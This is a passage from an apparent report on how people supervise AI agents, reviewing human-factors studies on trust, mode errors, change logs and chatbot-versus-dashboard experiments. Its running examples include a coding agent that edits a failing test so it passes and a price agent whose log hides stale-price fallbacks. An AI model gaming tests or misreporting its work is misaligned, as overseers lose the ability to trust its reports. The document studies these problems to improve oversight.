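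Users can leave a rare event out of their mental model simply because, by chance, they have never seen it. Suppose the price agent runs once every working day and falls back on an old page in one run out of 50. After six weeks, or 30 runs, the probability that this has never happened is 0.98^30, or about 55%. If the owner notices only one in five of these fallbacks because the display hides the rest, the probability that the owner has never noticed one is 0.996^30, or 89%. The owner will therefore most likely believe that the agent never uses old prices.

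Changes to the system also make old experience misleading. In the pilot survey, 54 reports were about typed entries that the computer rejected. The airline was using three slightly different software versions at once, and an entry that worked in one aircraft failed in the next. An update to an AI system can likewise introduce errors in cases that the old version got right, and users who have learned to trust the system in those cases have no reason to check.

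### Learning when an AI is wrong

The most valuable part of a supervisor's mental model is knowing when the system fails. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn this. Their experiments, which predate today's agents, used a game set on an assembly line. For each object, an AI recommended whether to call it defective, and participants either accepted the recommendation or worked out the answer themselves.

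An AI that is usually right may still not help a person who can't tell when it is wrong. Suppose accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16, and working out the answer independently earns nothing because of the time it takes. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a person who always accepts earns an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per recommendation. A person who knows exactly when the AI is wrong accepts only the correct recommendations and earns an average of 3.2 cents.

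Bansal and colleagues use the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. They varied how simple the boundary was to describe, whether the AI always or only sometimes failed on the wrong side of it, and how many features each object had. People found it easier to learn a boundary that was simple and consistent. For example, "wrong about every small red box" is easier to remember than "wrong about some small red boxes, depending on the weight and the label."

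Agents built on language models are hard to learn by this standard. The same request can succeed one day and fail the next, and their errors rarely depend on one visible feature. The game was also easier to learn from, because participants soon discovered whether they had been right to accept, whereas the shop owner may never find out that a price was a year old. As late as 2026, *Navigating AI Errors* reported little earlier research on how different patterns of AI error affect people's understanding.

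A person's trust in a system should follow from their mental model of it. The review *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes three ways trust can match reliability. Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and what the system can do. Resolution is how finely trust changes with the system's capability. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole.

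A user's trust can be well calibrated overall but have poor specificity. Suppose the price agent gets 95% of prices right when a supplier's page loads and 40% right when it doesn't, and that one page in ten fails to load. The agent is then right about 90% of the time, and an owner who trusts every price "about 90%" is perfectly calibrated on average. But 57% of the wrong prices come from pages that failed to load. If the display marked those rows, the owner could catch more than half of the errors by checking a tenth of the sheet.

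Lee and See divide the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A status table mostly shows performance, measured roughly by jobs finished. To understand the process, the owner has to read the trace or a good log.

### Modes and automation surprise

A mode is a setting that changes what an action does, as caps lock does on a keyboard. A mode error happens when a person does something that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Coding agents have modes too. "Tidy up the invoices folder" is a fairly safe request while the agent asks before each action, but less safe if the owner switched those questions off for an earlier job and forgot.

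On a simple device such as a word processor, a mode error does no harm until the user presses something. A flight computer also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or flies too slowly. Twenty-eight of the survey reports Sarter and Woods collected described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Such changes can lead to an automation surprise, in which the automation does something its user did not expect.

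Sarter and Woods discuss the 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore as an extreme case. The pilot had, apparently without realising it, put the aircraft into "open descent", a mode in which the engines idle and the aircraft keeps up its speed by losing height. Pilots could enter this mode in at least three ways, one of which was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within about 200 feet of the previous target. A pilot who didn't know how close the aircraft was to that target had no reason to expect a new mode, or to look for the small indication of it. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened.

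Displays can make such errors more likely. In one aircraft, pilots entered the rate of descent and the angle of descent in the same window, and the active mode determined how the computer interpreted the number. "Two thousand five hundred feet" and "two-point-five degrees" looked almost the same in the window, though they are hard to confuse when spoken.

Earl Wiener, who surveyed pilots in the 1980s, reported that the three most common questions in automated cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Sarter and Woods grouped the difficulties of the pilots they studied under the same questions. These questions roughly follow the levels of situation awareness. The pilots could in principle find most of the answers on the cockpit displays, but they had to collect them from several places, and they needed a good mental model to know where to look and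 what a reading meant.

Weak feedback and a faulty mental model sustain each other. A pilot who misunderstands a descent mode could correct the mistake if the display clearly showed what the mode was doing. Without that feedback, the misunderstanding persists. The shop's change log has the same effect when it records the new price but omits the failed page load. Each fallback then looks like an ordinary success and strengthens the owner's belief that agents stop when they lack information.

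### Checking a display for hidden states

Some wrong beliefs are the user's mistake, while others are unavoidable given what the display shows. Degani and Heymann (2002), in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, set out a method that helps to tell them apart. An analyst writes down:

1. the machine's states, and the events that move it from one to another;
2. what the display shows in each state;
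3. the user's model, meaning what the user takes the machine to be doing after each event or display that the user can see;
4. the differences between states that matter for the user's task.

The analyst then runs the machine and the user's model side by side, event by event, looking for any point where the user believes the machine is in one state when it is actually in another that calls for a different response.

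The method applies to the shop's status table. Suppose the price agent can be working, stuck, waiting for an answer or finished, but the table has only three labels because "running" covers both working and stuck. The owner needs to know whether to leave the agent alone, step in or check the result. At 10:14 a supplier's website stops responding, and the agent keeps requesting the same page.

| Time | Event | Agent's state | Label | Owner's belief | Right response |
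|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Owner starts the agent | Working | Running | Working | Leave it alone |
| 10:14 | Website stops responding | Stuck | Running | Working | Step in |
| 10:40 | Owner looks at the table | Stuck | Running | Working | Step in |

The two models stopped matching at 10:14, when the event changed the agent's state but not the label. The owner had no reason to change a belief that had been correct until then. Degani and Heymann call this kind of mismatch an error state.

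Teaching owners that "running" can include being stuck would make their mental models more accurate, but they still couldn't tell from the table whether a given agent was stuck. They would have to open the trace or guess.

The fix is to show something that changes when the agent gets stuck. Separate labels for "working" and "stuck" would be ideal, but software often cannot distinguish the two. A workable substitute is the time since the last new result, as in "running, nothing new for 5 minutes". If users take five minutes without a result as the sign of a stuck agent, a stuck agent still looks healthy until then, and a healthy agent in the middle of a long calculation looks stuck. A shorter limit reduces the delay but produces more false alarms.

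Many of an agent's states don't need separate labels. The price agent may be reading a page or writing to the spreadsheet, but the owner should leave it alone in either case, so the label "running" can safely cover both.

Degani and Heymann's comparison also reveals when users are wrong about what the controls can do. A user may expect a button to have an effect that it does not have, such as expecting "stop" to cancel an order the agent has already placed. Users also sometimes wait for an agent to finish because they do not know they can redirect it in the middle of a run.

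The method suits machines whose states we can list. Degani and Heymann applied it to the autopilot of a commercial aircraft, which has a fixed set of modes. One of an agent's most important states is being busy doing the wrong thing, and there is no reliable test for that. When the bug agent altered the test, any display that measures progress would have shown it as working well.

### The agent as a colleague

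Many people who write about agents assume that a chat window encourages users to think of the agent as a human colleague. There is good evidence that people respond socially to computers with little prompting. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Nass, Moon and Carney had participants work with a computer and then rate its performance. Those who answered on the same computer gave more favorable ratings than those who used a different computer or paper.

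The words used to introduce a system also affect how people judge it. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe et al., 2020), 260 people conversed with what they believed was an AI, but hidden people wrote the replies. The researchers varied only the metaphor in the description that participants read beforehand. Participants whose metaphor suggested low competence later rated the system more favourably than those whose metaphor suggested high competence, probably because the system exceeded the first group's expectations.

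Not everyone thinks of an AI agent as a colleague. Mehmood and colleagues, as summarized by Rismani and colleagues, found that people picture language models in very different ways, from helpful tools to suspicious actors. Gero and colleagues studied an AI agent in a cooperative game and found that players' mental models included how the agent behaved in general, what it knew about various topics, and how it produced a single response. A user can talk to an agent as if it were a person and still hold quite technical beliefs about it.

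None of these studies isolates the effect of display format. Neither the assembly-line experiments nor the studies by Nass et al., Khadpe et al., Rismani et al., or Sarter and Woods compared a chat with a dashboard for the same system. Their results make it plausible that chat encourages users to form a human-like model, but they don't show that a dashboard would prevent one, especially if it gives each agent a name and a profile picture. The word "agent" may also encourage a human-like model.

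Thinking of the agent as a colleague lets newcomers delegate a job on the first day without a manual, because they already know how to state a goal, mention a deadline and answer a question. It also helps people predict fairly well what the agent will do to reach a goal. For example, an owner who asks what a sensible assistant would do after finding a locked folder will correctly guess that the agent might ask for access.

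Comparing an agent to a human colleague misleads users when they assume that traits which usually go together in people also go together in agents. A programmer who can trace a double discount through eleven files normally also knows not to make a failing test pass by changing its expected total. An agent may have the skill without the judgement, so extending trust from one task to the next, which is reasonable with a person, produces trust with poor specificity. A confident report is also weaker evidence of good work than it would be from a colleague, because a language model can write fluently about work that went badly. And a colleague told today that old prices are unacceptable will probably remember next month, while a new session with an agent may start without the correction unless it was saved in a file or setting.

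The words in a status display also suggest analogies. People say a washing machine is "running," and a running washing machine is nearly always doing its job. An owner who applies this analogy to the price agent will expect it to finish by itself, and will leave it requesting the same dead page until the meeting is over.

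## Experiments on catching up with a changing situation after an interruption

A shop owner returning from a meeting has to work out what three agents did over the past 40 minutes. The closest controlled experiments used simulated air defence and drone control. Participants left a changing display for 24 seconds to about two minutes, and researchers measured what they noticed when they returned.

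### Why people miss changes

Change blindness is the failure to notice a visible change. A change normally attracts attention because something flickers or moves. In a typical laboratory demonstration, people see two pictures of a scene that differ in one prominent element. Even a brief blank screen between the pictures hides the flicker, so people need time and effort to find the difference. An interruption also hides the flicker.

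Someone who missed a change can only compare the display with their memory of how it looked before. St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, argue that this memory is usually too sparse for this comparison, because people take in only the details they need at the time. On a map of moving aircraft, the viewer also has to work out which symbol was in the corner two minutes ago.

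A status table that gives only the present state does not show how much has changed since the owner left. "Four of six suppliers done" is good progress if one was done when the owner left, but a sign of trouble if four already were.

### A change log linked to the map

Human-factors researchers Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John built a tool called Change History Explicit (CHEX) so that users wouldn't have to remember changes themselves. It lists each significant change in a table beside the map, with the time, the aircraft and a short description. Users can sort the table, and selecting a row highlights the aircraft on the map.

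They first published results in 2003 and reviewed them later, as Smallman and St. John, in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*. Undergraduates watched the airspace around a simulated warship and reported the most threatening changes in the aircraft's behaviour. They did this both while watching and after a minute of mental arithmetic. Some had 13 aircraft on the screen and others 40. The experiment compared four displays:

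- a map of the current situation, comparable to what Navy operators had;
- the map with a plain text list of changes in order of time;
- the map with the list and a red circle around each changed aircraft;
- the map with CHEX.

With the map alone, participants correctly identified 34% of critical changes. They had expected to do better, since their confidence ratings dropped by 26% after they tried the task. Confidence ratings rose among participants who used CHEX.

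On the crowded display, CHEX improved identification speed by 80% over the map alone and by 40% over the alert circles. If an 80% improvement means 1.8 times the speed, people needed a little over half the time they needed with the map alone. The plain list also helped, but its users had to find each listed aircraft on the map themselves. Adding circles to the list did not help further. All the circles looked alike, so they cluttered the map without showing which change mattered.

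### Replay compared with a log

An alternative to a log is to replay what happened. *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) tested this with 35 people, divided among five displays. Each person watched three 15-minute scenarios with about 50 aircraft and an average of 36 significant changes. The screen went blank five times per scenario, three times for 30 seconds and twice for two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

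About half of the changes were aircraft crossing a ring drawn 75, 50 or 25 miles from the ship. These crossings were fairly easy to infer, because an aircraft just inside a ring has probably just crossed it. Other changes, such as a sudden drop in altitude or a turn towards the ship, left less evidence on the map.

| Display | What it added to the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Map alone | Nothing | 60% of changes reported |
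| Fast replay | The missed period at 20 times normal speed | 60% reported |
| Annotated replay | The same, with a red triangle and a sound at each change | Nearly 80% reported |
| Live markers | Triangles that stayed on the map until the user reported the change | Few changes missed, but the most wrong identifications |
| CHEX | The linked log, with a sound for each new row | 100% reported, with the fewest wrong identifications |

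The percentages come from Smallman and St. John's review. The total for the map alone combines two situations. According to St. John and Smallman, people missed 30% of the changes that happened while they were watching and as many as 48% of those that happened during an interruption.

After an interruption, users of plain replay took an average of 32 seconds to report a change, longer than the 23 seconds taken by people who had only the map and no aid. Users of CHEX took 10 seconds. The replay showed a two-minute absence in six seconds, but users still had to spot the changes themselves, and they were not watching the current situation while it played.

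Users of plain replay nevertheless started it more than 30 times per scenario, although there were only five interruptions, and they used it as much in the last scenario as in the first. St. John and colleagues attribute this to "naive realism", a misplaced faith in displays that reproduce events as they happened. How often people use a catch-up tool is a poor measure of how much it helps them.

The live triangle markers drew people to the right aircraft but didn't show what had changed. People had to guess from the aircraft's current position and readings, and they often guessed wrong. An unread-message dot beside an agent's name has the same limitation.

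The 100% result needs a careful reading because the log accurately listed the same changes that participants had to report. People who used it reported visible changes in about one second, so they were doing little more than copying from the table. Smallman and St. John say they did not address how software would detect significant changes, so their experiments show how to present an accurate list of changes but not how well a real product could compile one. The groups were also small, and the people who ran the tests had designed the winning tool.

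### Recovery tools for drone supervisors

Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, suspected that replay had failed because its users could not choose what to watch. They gave people supervising four drones a timeline with an icon for each past event. In one version, clicking an icon showed the map at that moment. The other version also let users replay any stretch they chose at about ten times normal speed. A comparison group had no timeline, but everyone had a chat window whose message history showed critical events in red.

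Nine students took part, and each left the room six times for about two minutes. Those with a timeline reported 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for those without one. With about three people per display, the difference is only a trend, and recovery times did not differ reliably either. The paper reports the improvement in simple decisions as significant, but its p-value of 0.102 is above even the lenient threshold of 0.1 that the researchers had set.

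Participants without a timeline glanced at the map or the messages and acted at once if the change was obvious. Those with one usually checked both the icons and the messages before acting, which took time but led them to events that needed a closer look. Several found the timeline cluttered. They relied on the icons for threats and targets, which affected what they had to do next, and used the drone status icons mainly to fill in the report that the experimenters requested.

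A follow-up tested the timeline in a different job. Wan, Scott and Cummings (2007), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations*, had 12 people each command a simulated team that used drones to protect a convoy, and gave half of them the timeline. The researchers called each commander away for a minute at a time and scored the first decision the commander made after returning. Scott, Wan and colleagues (2008), in *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations*, describe the same experiment and conclude that the timeline slowed recovery but improved decisions.

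The data barely support either half of that conclusion. When several responses were possible, three of the six people with the timeline chose the best one, compared with one of the six without it. Chance could easily produce a difference of two people. The slowdown came mostly from participants with military training, who took an average of 36 seconds to act on a complex situation with the timeline and 11 seconds without it. Those averages appear to come from only two and three people, respectively. Everyone else averaged about 17 seconds with the timeline and 16 without it.

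Only two of the six people with the timeline clicked on it. Participants found it distracting to look back and forth between the timeline, which was on a tablet, and the main displays on the wall. Most also thought it repeated information they already had. Wan and colleagues had designed it to gather that information in one place, but participants preferred to compare the map with their memory of it, sometimes also noting the time they left so they could look up messages that arrived afterward. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether event timelines work, but it suggests that people may ignore one placed away from the main displays.

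### When a log makes things worse

Two larger experiments at Université Laval in Quebec found that a change log could do harm. In both, students had to do several jobs at once to defend a simulated ship. They classified each aircraft from five readings, judged how soon hostile ones would arrive and fired missiles at them. They also had to recheck aircraft, because some turned hostile later.

Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015), in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, interrupted 62 students for 24 seconds at a time. One group had a log modelled on CHEX, another had a time-based display, and a third had no aid. The time-based display showed each aircraft as a bar that moved towards a line marking the moment it would hit the ship. After an interruption, people took their first action in an average of 2.1 seconds without an aid, 2.6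 with the log and 3.0 with the time-based display. People with the time-based display also destroyed hostile aircraft later than those without an aid. People with the log showed a similar tendency, but it was not statistically reliable.

This experiment tested resuming work more than catching up. To isolate the effect of a break in concentration, the researchers made sure that no aircraft turned hostile during the interruption or in the 20 seconds before and after it. The log therefore contained no critical changes, and consulting it could only lose people time. In the 40 seconds after an interruption, they spent only about 5% of their time looking at it. The group without an aid moved their eyes between more areas of the screen, which may have helped them to recover.

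Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, tested a log during uninterrupted work. In their first experiment, 51 students did the full set of jobs. Those with the log missed 14.9% of critical changes and those without it missed 13.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. But hostile aircraft hit the ships of students with the log more often, and these students rated the work as more mentally demanding.

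Eye tracking showed that the students with the log more often looked at a changed aircraft, or at its entry in the log, without responding to the change. Change blindness can therefore occur either because people never look at a change or because they are too busy to take it in when they do. A log gives people a second chance to look, but it also takes up some of the attention they need to understand what they see.

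In their second experiment, Vallières and colleagues removed the other jobs. The computer classified the aircraft, and another 39 students only had to spot those that turned hostile. The log now reduced misses substantially, sped up detection and made the work feel easier. These students spent 11.5% of the time looking at the log, compared with 2.4% among students who also had the other jobs.

### Why the results differ

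The simplest explanation would be that the Quebec logs were poorly filtered. In St. John and colleagues' experiment, every row recorded a change worth reporting, and a sound announced each one. In Vallières and colleagues' log, only 8 of the 33 changes in each scenario were critical. New entries appeared without a sound, and the table did not mark the critical ones.

The amount of other work clearly mattered, because the same cluttered log worked well when spotting changes was the only task. Poor filtering therefore cannot fully explain the results. A well-filtered log might still have helped busy students, but neither Quebec experiment tested one.

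How researchers counted success also mattered. St. John and colleagues asked people to report changes, which are what a log lists. The Quebec students with several jobs got credit for noticing a change if they acted on the right aircraft within 15 seconds, even if they had clicked on it for another reason. Vallières and colleagues think this made their figures for missed changes too low. This scoring may also have hidden some of the log's benefit, but it would not explain the extra hits on the ship.

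At 10:40, catching up is the shop owner's main job, so the owner has attention to spare for a log, as the students in the single-task experiment did. At 11:15, the owner is on the phone with a customer and has less attention for the same log. St. John and Smallman suggest that displays should make new information prominent when someone returns and keep it to the side while they are busy. In another of their experiments, people supervising a mission could view key messages more easily on a map that showed only the new ones, and older ones on request, than on a map that showed every message.

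### From aircraft to agents

Replaying a missed period is like rereading an agent's conversation from the point where the owner left. Both show events in their original order, and the person has to find the ones that matter. A map of current positions is like a status board that shows only current states. The naval experiments favour a linked change log over both the replay and the map.

The comparison is unfair to conversations because replay showed aircraft moving but didn't describe the changes in words. An agent's history contains sentences such as "the old figure was out of date", which the owner can skim, search or stop to think about. The mission experiments that St. John and Smallman describe are a better comparison. In these, icons summarised the time, sender and topic of each message. After an interruption, people found the answers to questions about what they had missed more easily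 by scanning the icons than by searching chat messages. St. John and Smallman give no figures for this result, and the messages came from simulated teammates rather than an AI agent.

A status board is also better than a bare map. The label "waiting for you, since 10:07" shows the state and when it began, so the owner doesn't have to remember either. The owner also has only three agents to track, rather than 50 aircraft. The naval results are a stronger argument against boards that omit times and recent events than against status boards in general.

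The biggest difference is in what counts as a significant change. Software can detect with a simple calculation that an aircraft has crossed a 50-mile ring, and almost as easily that the bug agent edited a test, but it can't detect whether the edit was justified. People in the naval task were finished once they had named the change, whereas the owner who finds the edited test still has to judge the edit. These experiments therefore provide evidence about how people notice changes and catch up, but almost none about how they verify an agent's work.

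Time pressure also differs. A 20-second delay matters when an aircraft is approaching a ship, but rarely when an agent has been idle for half an hour. The number of changes people missed altogether is more relevant to the owner.

### When the detector is wrong

A log of significant changes depends on software to identify them. The software sometimes flags changes that need no attention (false alarms) or leaves out changes that do (misses).

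Suppose a detector checks 1,000 steps in the agents' work, of which 20 need a person. It catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980:

| | Needs a person | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alerts (27%) are real. The proportion is low because steps that need a person are rare, not because the detector is especially bad. The alerts still save the owner a lot of time, since at one minute per step, checking 67 steps takes just over an hour, while checking all 1,000 would take nearly 17 hours.

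Reducing false alarms increases the share of alerts that are real more than catching the last few real problems does. If the detector caught all 20 problems, 29% of its alerts would be real. If it still caught 18 but wrongly flagged 2.5% of the problem-free cases instead of 5%, 42% of its alerts would be real.

In practice, a designer usually has to trade catching more problems against raising fewer false alarms. A stricter setting might catch 70% of the real cases and wrongly flag 1% of the rest, producing about 24 alerts, 14 of them real. Compared with the original setting, the owner would get about 39 fewer false alarms but miss four more problems. That would be worthwhile if the missed problems were duplicated files, but not if they were deleted databases.

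False alarms add to the interaction time that limits fan-out, and they may lead people to ignore alerts altogether, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. If the owner in the example opened only half of the 67 alerts, chosen at random, the expected number of real problems found would drop from 18 to 9. Yet people cannot do without interruptions. McFarlane and Latorella (2002), in *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design*, point out that many jobs require people to supervise "background autonomous services", which is one reason to let a computer interrupt them.

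In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Flight Control* (2006), Dixon and Wickens distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is continuing other work when no alert sounds. False alarms mainly weaken compliance, while misses mainly weaken reliance, because people who know the detector misses things go back to checking for themselves.

None of the CHEX experiments introduced errors into the log, so they did not measure either effect. The first experiment by Vallières and colleagues came closest to testing false alarms, because about 24% of the changes in its log were critical, close to the 27% of alerts that are real in the example. Students with several jobs to do rarely looked at this log. But they looked at it about as often at the end of the session as at the start, so the unimportant entries do not seem to have led them to ignore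 it. Vallières and colleagues think the students were too busy to look. The unimportant entries also accurately recorded real changes, which may annoy people less than false alerts do.

The eye-tracking data from the single-task experiment give some reason for concern about changes that a log misses. In the 15 seconds after a change that they detected, students without the log looked at the changed aircraft on the radar for an average of 1.6 seconds. Students with the log looked at the aircraft on the radar for less than one second and at its log entry for about two seconds. This served them well because the log was complete. If it had left out a change, they would have had less chance of seeing it on the radar.

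A display can reduce the harm from a detector's errors without making the detector more accurate. In another experiment by St. John, Smallman and colleagues, simple rules rated how threatening each aircraft was, and the display faded the less threatening ones instead of removing them. Performance improved substantially, and an aircraft that the rules had underrated would still have been on the screen. A log for agents could likewise list routine steps in grey below the flagged ones. Linking each entry to what changed also reduces the time spent on false alarms, because the owner can dismiss a harmless edit after one click.

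## Experiments comparing chatbots with dashboards

Researchers compare conversation with a graphical display by giving people the same information and varying how they get it. In the experiments below, people answered questions about stored data, made decisions or edited records. None supervised an agent during a long run, so the results apply only indirectly to the shop owner.

### Factory data by chat or by dashboard

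Two 2026 papers from a research group at the University of Pisa and Brunel University describe such experiments. The two experiments had similar designs but no participants in common. In the first, 20 students used both a chatbot and a dashboard. The researchers used the results to decide how many people the second experiment needed. One author of both papers has a senior role at Zerynth, the industrial analytics company whose dashboard the students used.

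The second experiment, reported in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), involved 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Of these, 64 used a chatbot and 70 used a dashboard modelled on Zerynth's. Both used the same year of synthetic machine data. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and looked up its answers in that data.

The managers completed three tasks of increasing difficulty, always in the same order. The first was to find the day with the lowest consumption. The other two required them to combine more figures and weigh several constraints. After each task they filled in a standard questionnaire about how demanding it had felt.

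| | First task | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with chatbot | 93% | 87% | 47% |
| Score with dashboard | 86% | 83% | 50% |
| Time with chatbot | 81 s | 209 s | 380 s |
| Time with dashboard | 118 s | 181 s | 339 s |
| Extra workload with dashboard (model units) | 1.74 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The chatbot was clearly faster on the first task, but the time differences on the other two could be due to chance. Neither interface was reliably more accurate overall. Users found the dashboard more demanding on all three tasks. The paper's estimates show that this difference shrank by about half on harder tasks but remained reliable, although its discussion says the difference disappeared.

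Figliè and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's advantages fade as tasks become more complex, but practice may explain the results better. The third task was much harder than the second, with average scores falling from 85% to 49%, yet the gaps between the chatbot and the dashboard in workload and relative speed hardly changed. Almost all of the change came between the first and second tasks, as one would expect if dashboard users spent the first task learning to use the dashboard. Because everyone did the tasks in the same order, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

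Nearly half of the chatbot users (29 of 64) pasted some of the task's wording into the chat, which is possible only when someone has already written the question. They finished about a minute sooner on average than those who did not, but users chose whether to paste, so pasting may not be why they were faster.

Despite the chatbot users' lower workload, managers in the two groups gave similar ratings of their willingness to act on what they had learned from their tool alone. Chatbot users were more willing than dashboard users to rely on what they had learned if they could first verify it with another analytical tool.

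### Why people wanted the dashboard too

*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compares a chatbot with a graphical interface. Each participant did one lookup task and one decision task with each interface. The participants were students, most of them in computer science. One decision task was to identify the cutting machine that would benefit most from switching itself off when idle. Students were reliably faster with the chatbot on two of the four tasks and more accurate on one, but only ten students used each interface for each task.

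Afterwards, the students said which interface they would choose in different circumstances. They preferred the chatbot by 15 to 3 when speed mattered and by 14 to 2 when they needed a direct answer. When they needed to be confident, 18 chose the dashboard, two chose both and nobody chose the chatbot alone. They split eight to eight on a more general question about confidence in the interfaces, so the wording seems to matter.

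One student described the chatbot as "one shot, in the sense that you ask, he answers". Students using it didn't have to find the right view, remember values or compare them by hand. But they couldn't see where an answer came from, while on the dashboard they could look at the underlying values. Some who doubted the chatbot's answer asked again to see whether it changed, which tests only whether the chatbot is consistent.

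The students also valued the dashboard for its overview. One said it was useful before you know what to ask, and the chatbot was useful once you do. But one student complained of zooming in on a machine and not finding the way back, and others complained of having to open the same views repeatedly to compare machines. When students lacked confidence in the dashboard, they often blamed their own inexperience, whereas with the chatbot they more often blamed the system.

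Each task had a fixed interface, so the students could not go back to the dashboard to check a chatbot's answer. In interviews, they described what they would have liked to do, but this does not establish whether they would have checked when busy.

### Asking an agent or doing it yourself

The factory chatbots only answered questions. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that could also act. It was part of a website for managing posts and user accounts, and ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. On request, the assistant could do anything a person could do for the experiment's tasks using the site's pages and forms.

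Seventy-three undergraduates did the same 16 short tasks, such as editing a post, counting users of one nationality or deleting an account. One group had no assistant, a second group could use the assistant as they liked, and the researchers told a third group to use it as much as possible.

| Group | Clicks per task | Pages opened per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 10.0 | 2.1 | 48.2 s |
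| Free to choose | 8.1 | 1.9 | 51.9 s |
| Told to use the assistant | 5.7 | 1.6 | 46.6 s |

Users needed fewer clicks with the assistant but were not measurably faster. The recorded time included writing the request, waiting for the reply and looking at the result, which probably used up the time saved by clicking less. The tasks were short, which left little time to save and makes the result weak evidence about jobs that would take a person an hour.

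Dizon and colleagues found no evidence that people used the assistant less for riskier operations, contrary to their expectation. The students sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task for both deletions and read-only tasks, and 0.25 for updates. The differences between task types could be due to chance. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in use, and some students who were told to rely on the assistant hardly used it.

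This finding doesn't show that people ignore risk when they delegate. We can't tell from a message count whether a request was careless or carefully worded, and the accounts and posts existed only for the experiment, so the students had nothing to lose from a wrong deletion. The paper also reports no error rates. Still, designers can't count on users to keep dangerous jobs away from an agent. Dizon and colleagues recommend previews, confirmations and undo options at least as strong as those for manual work, though they did not test these safeguards.

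The website had one feature to help students check the assistant's work. After the assistant changed something, the website opened the page where the change appeared. For example, a student who had asked for a new profile description saw the profile as well as the assistant's message about it. Everyone with the assistant had this feature, so the experiment can't show whether it helped them catch mistakes.

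### Trust in a system that is wrong

An earlier experiment varied both the interface and the quality of the advice. In *To Trust or Not To Trust*, Gupta, Basu and colleagues (2022) had people search for student housing in the Dutch city of Delft. In each search, only one house met all the requirements. Half of the participants used a web form, and the other half used a chatbot that predated today's language models. The system then recommended a house, which they could accept or compare with a full list. For half of each group, the recommendation was right if they had entered the requirements correctly, while for the other half it was always wrong.

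| Interface and advice | Trust score (1 to 5) | Opened the full list | Chose the right house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, right | 3.87 | 38% | 65% |
| Web form, right | 2.35 | 72% | 63% |
| Chat, wrong | 3.45 | 65% | 42% |
| Web form, wrong | 2.37 | 86% | 53% |

People trusted the chatbot that was always wrong more than the web form that gave good advice. However, the trust score averaged answers about many things, including ease of use and interface quality, so it partly measures how much people liked the system. Chat users still trusted good advice more than bad, while the web form's score was the same for both.

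People's behavior is stronger evidence than the trust score. When the advice was wrong, they could find the right house only by opening the list. Chat users opened it in 65% of their searches and found the right house in 42%, while web form users opened it in 86% and found the right house in 53%. When they did open the list, chat users succeeded about 65% of the time and form users about 62%, so chat users were just as good at judging the houses they saw but looked less often. The difference in overall success could be due to chance, but the difference in how often they opened the list is too large for that.

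*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether conversation helps people use explanations of an AI's advice. Each of 306 participants judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their answer. The AI was right on 70% of the applications.

One group saw only the recommendation. The others could also explore five kinds of explanation, such as which facts about the applicant had counted most, or the smallest change that would have reversed the recommendation. These explanations came through a dashboard, a scripted chat with buttons, or a free conversation with a GPT-4 agent. Another version of the scripted chat also prompted people to reconsider their own reasons, but it made no reliable difference to trust or reliance.

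| Group | Final answer agreed with AI | Kept a correct answer when AI disagreed | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 86% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 89% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| GPT-4 agent | 89% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

Explanations led people to abandon correct answers in every interface. Overreliance did not differ reliably between the dashboard and the scripted chat, so the conversational format alone had no clear effect. Overreliance was reliably worse with the GPT-4 agent than with the dashboard, and the agent's users were also worse at identifying which facts had most influenced the AI's recommendations. Every group scored below the 70% that a participant could have achieved by accepting every recommendation.

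The percentages for keeping a correct answer are based on few decisions. The AI was wrong on only three of the ten applications, so each participant had at most three chances to resist bad advice. Participants who had already made the same three mistakes as the AI had no chance to do so, and the averages may depend on how the analysis scored them.

He and colleagues write in their abstract that conversation produced better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but their tests found no significant difference in either. They had not included the GPT-4 agent in their registered plan. The agent rephrased and expanded on the explanations, so its information was not quite the same as the dashboard's. The experiment can't show whether people were swayed by the free conversation, the fluent wording or the added content.

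Haste probably didn't cause the overreliance, since users of the GPT-4 agent took almost twice as long as dashboard users. He and colleagues suggest that explanations made people overestimate how well they understood the AI. Rismani and colleagues proposed something similar for users of their writing assistant, but neither experiment tested this idea directly.

### Knowing what to ask

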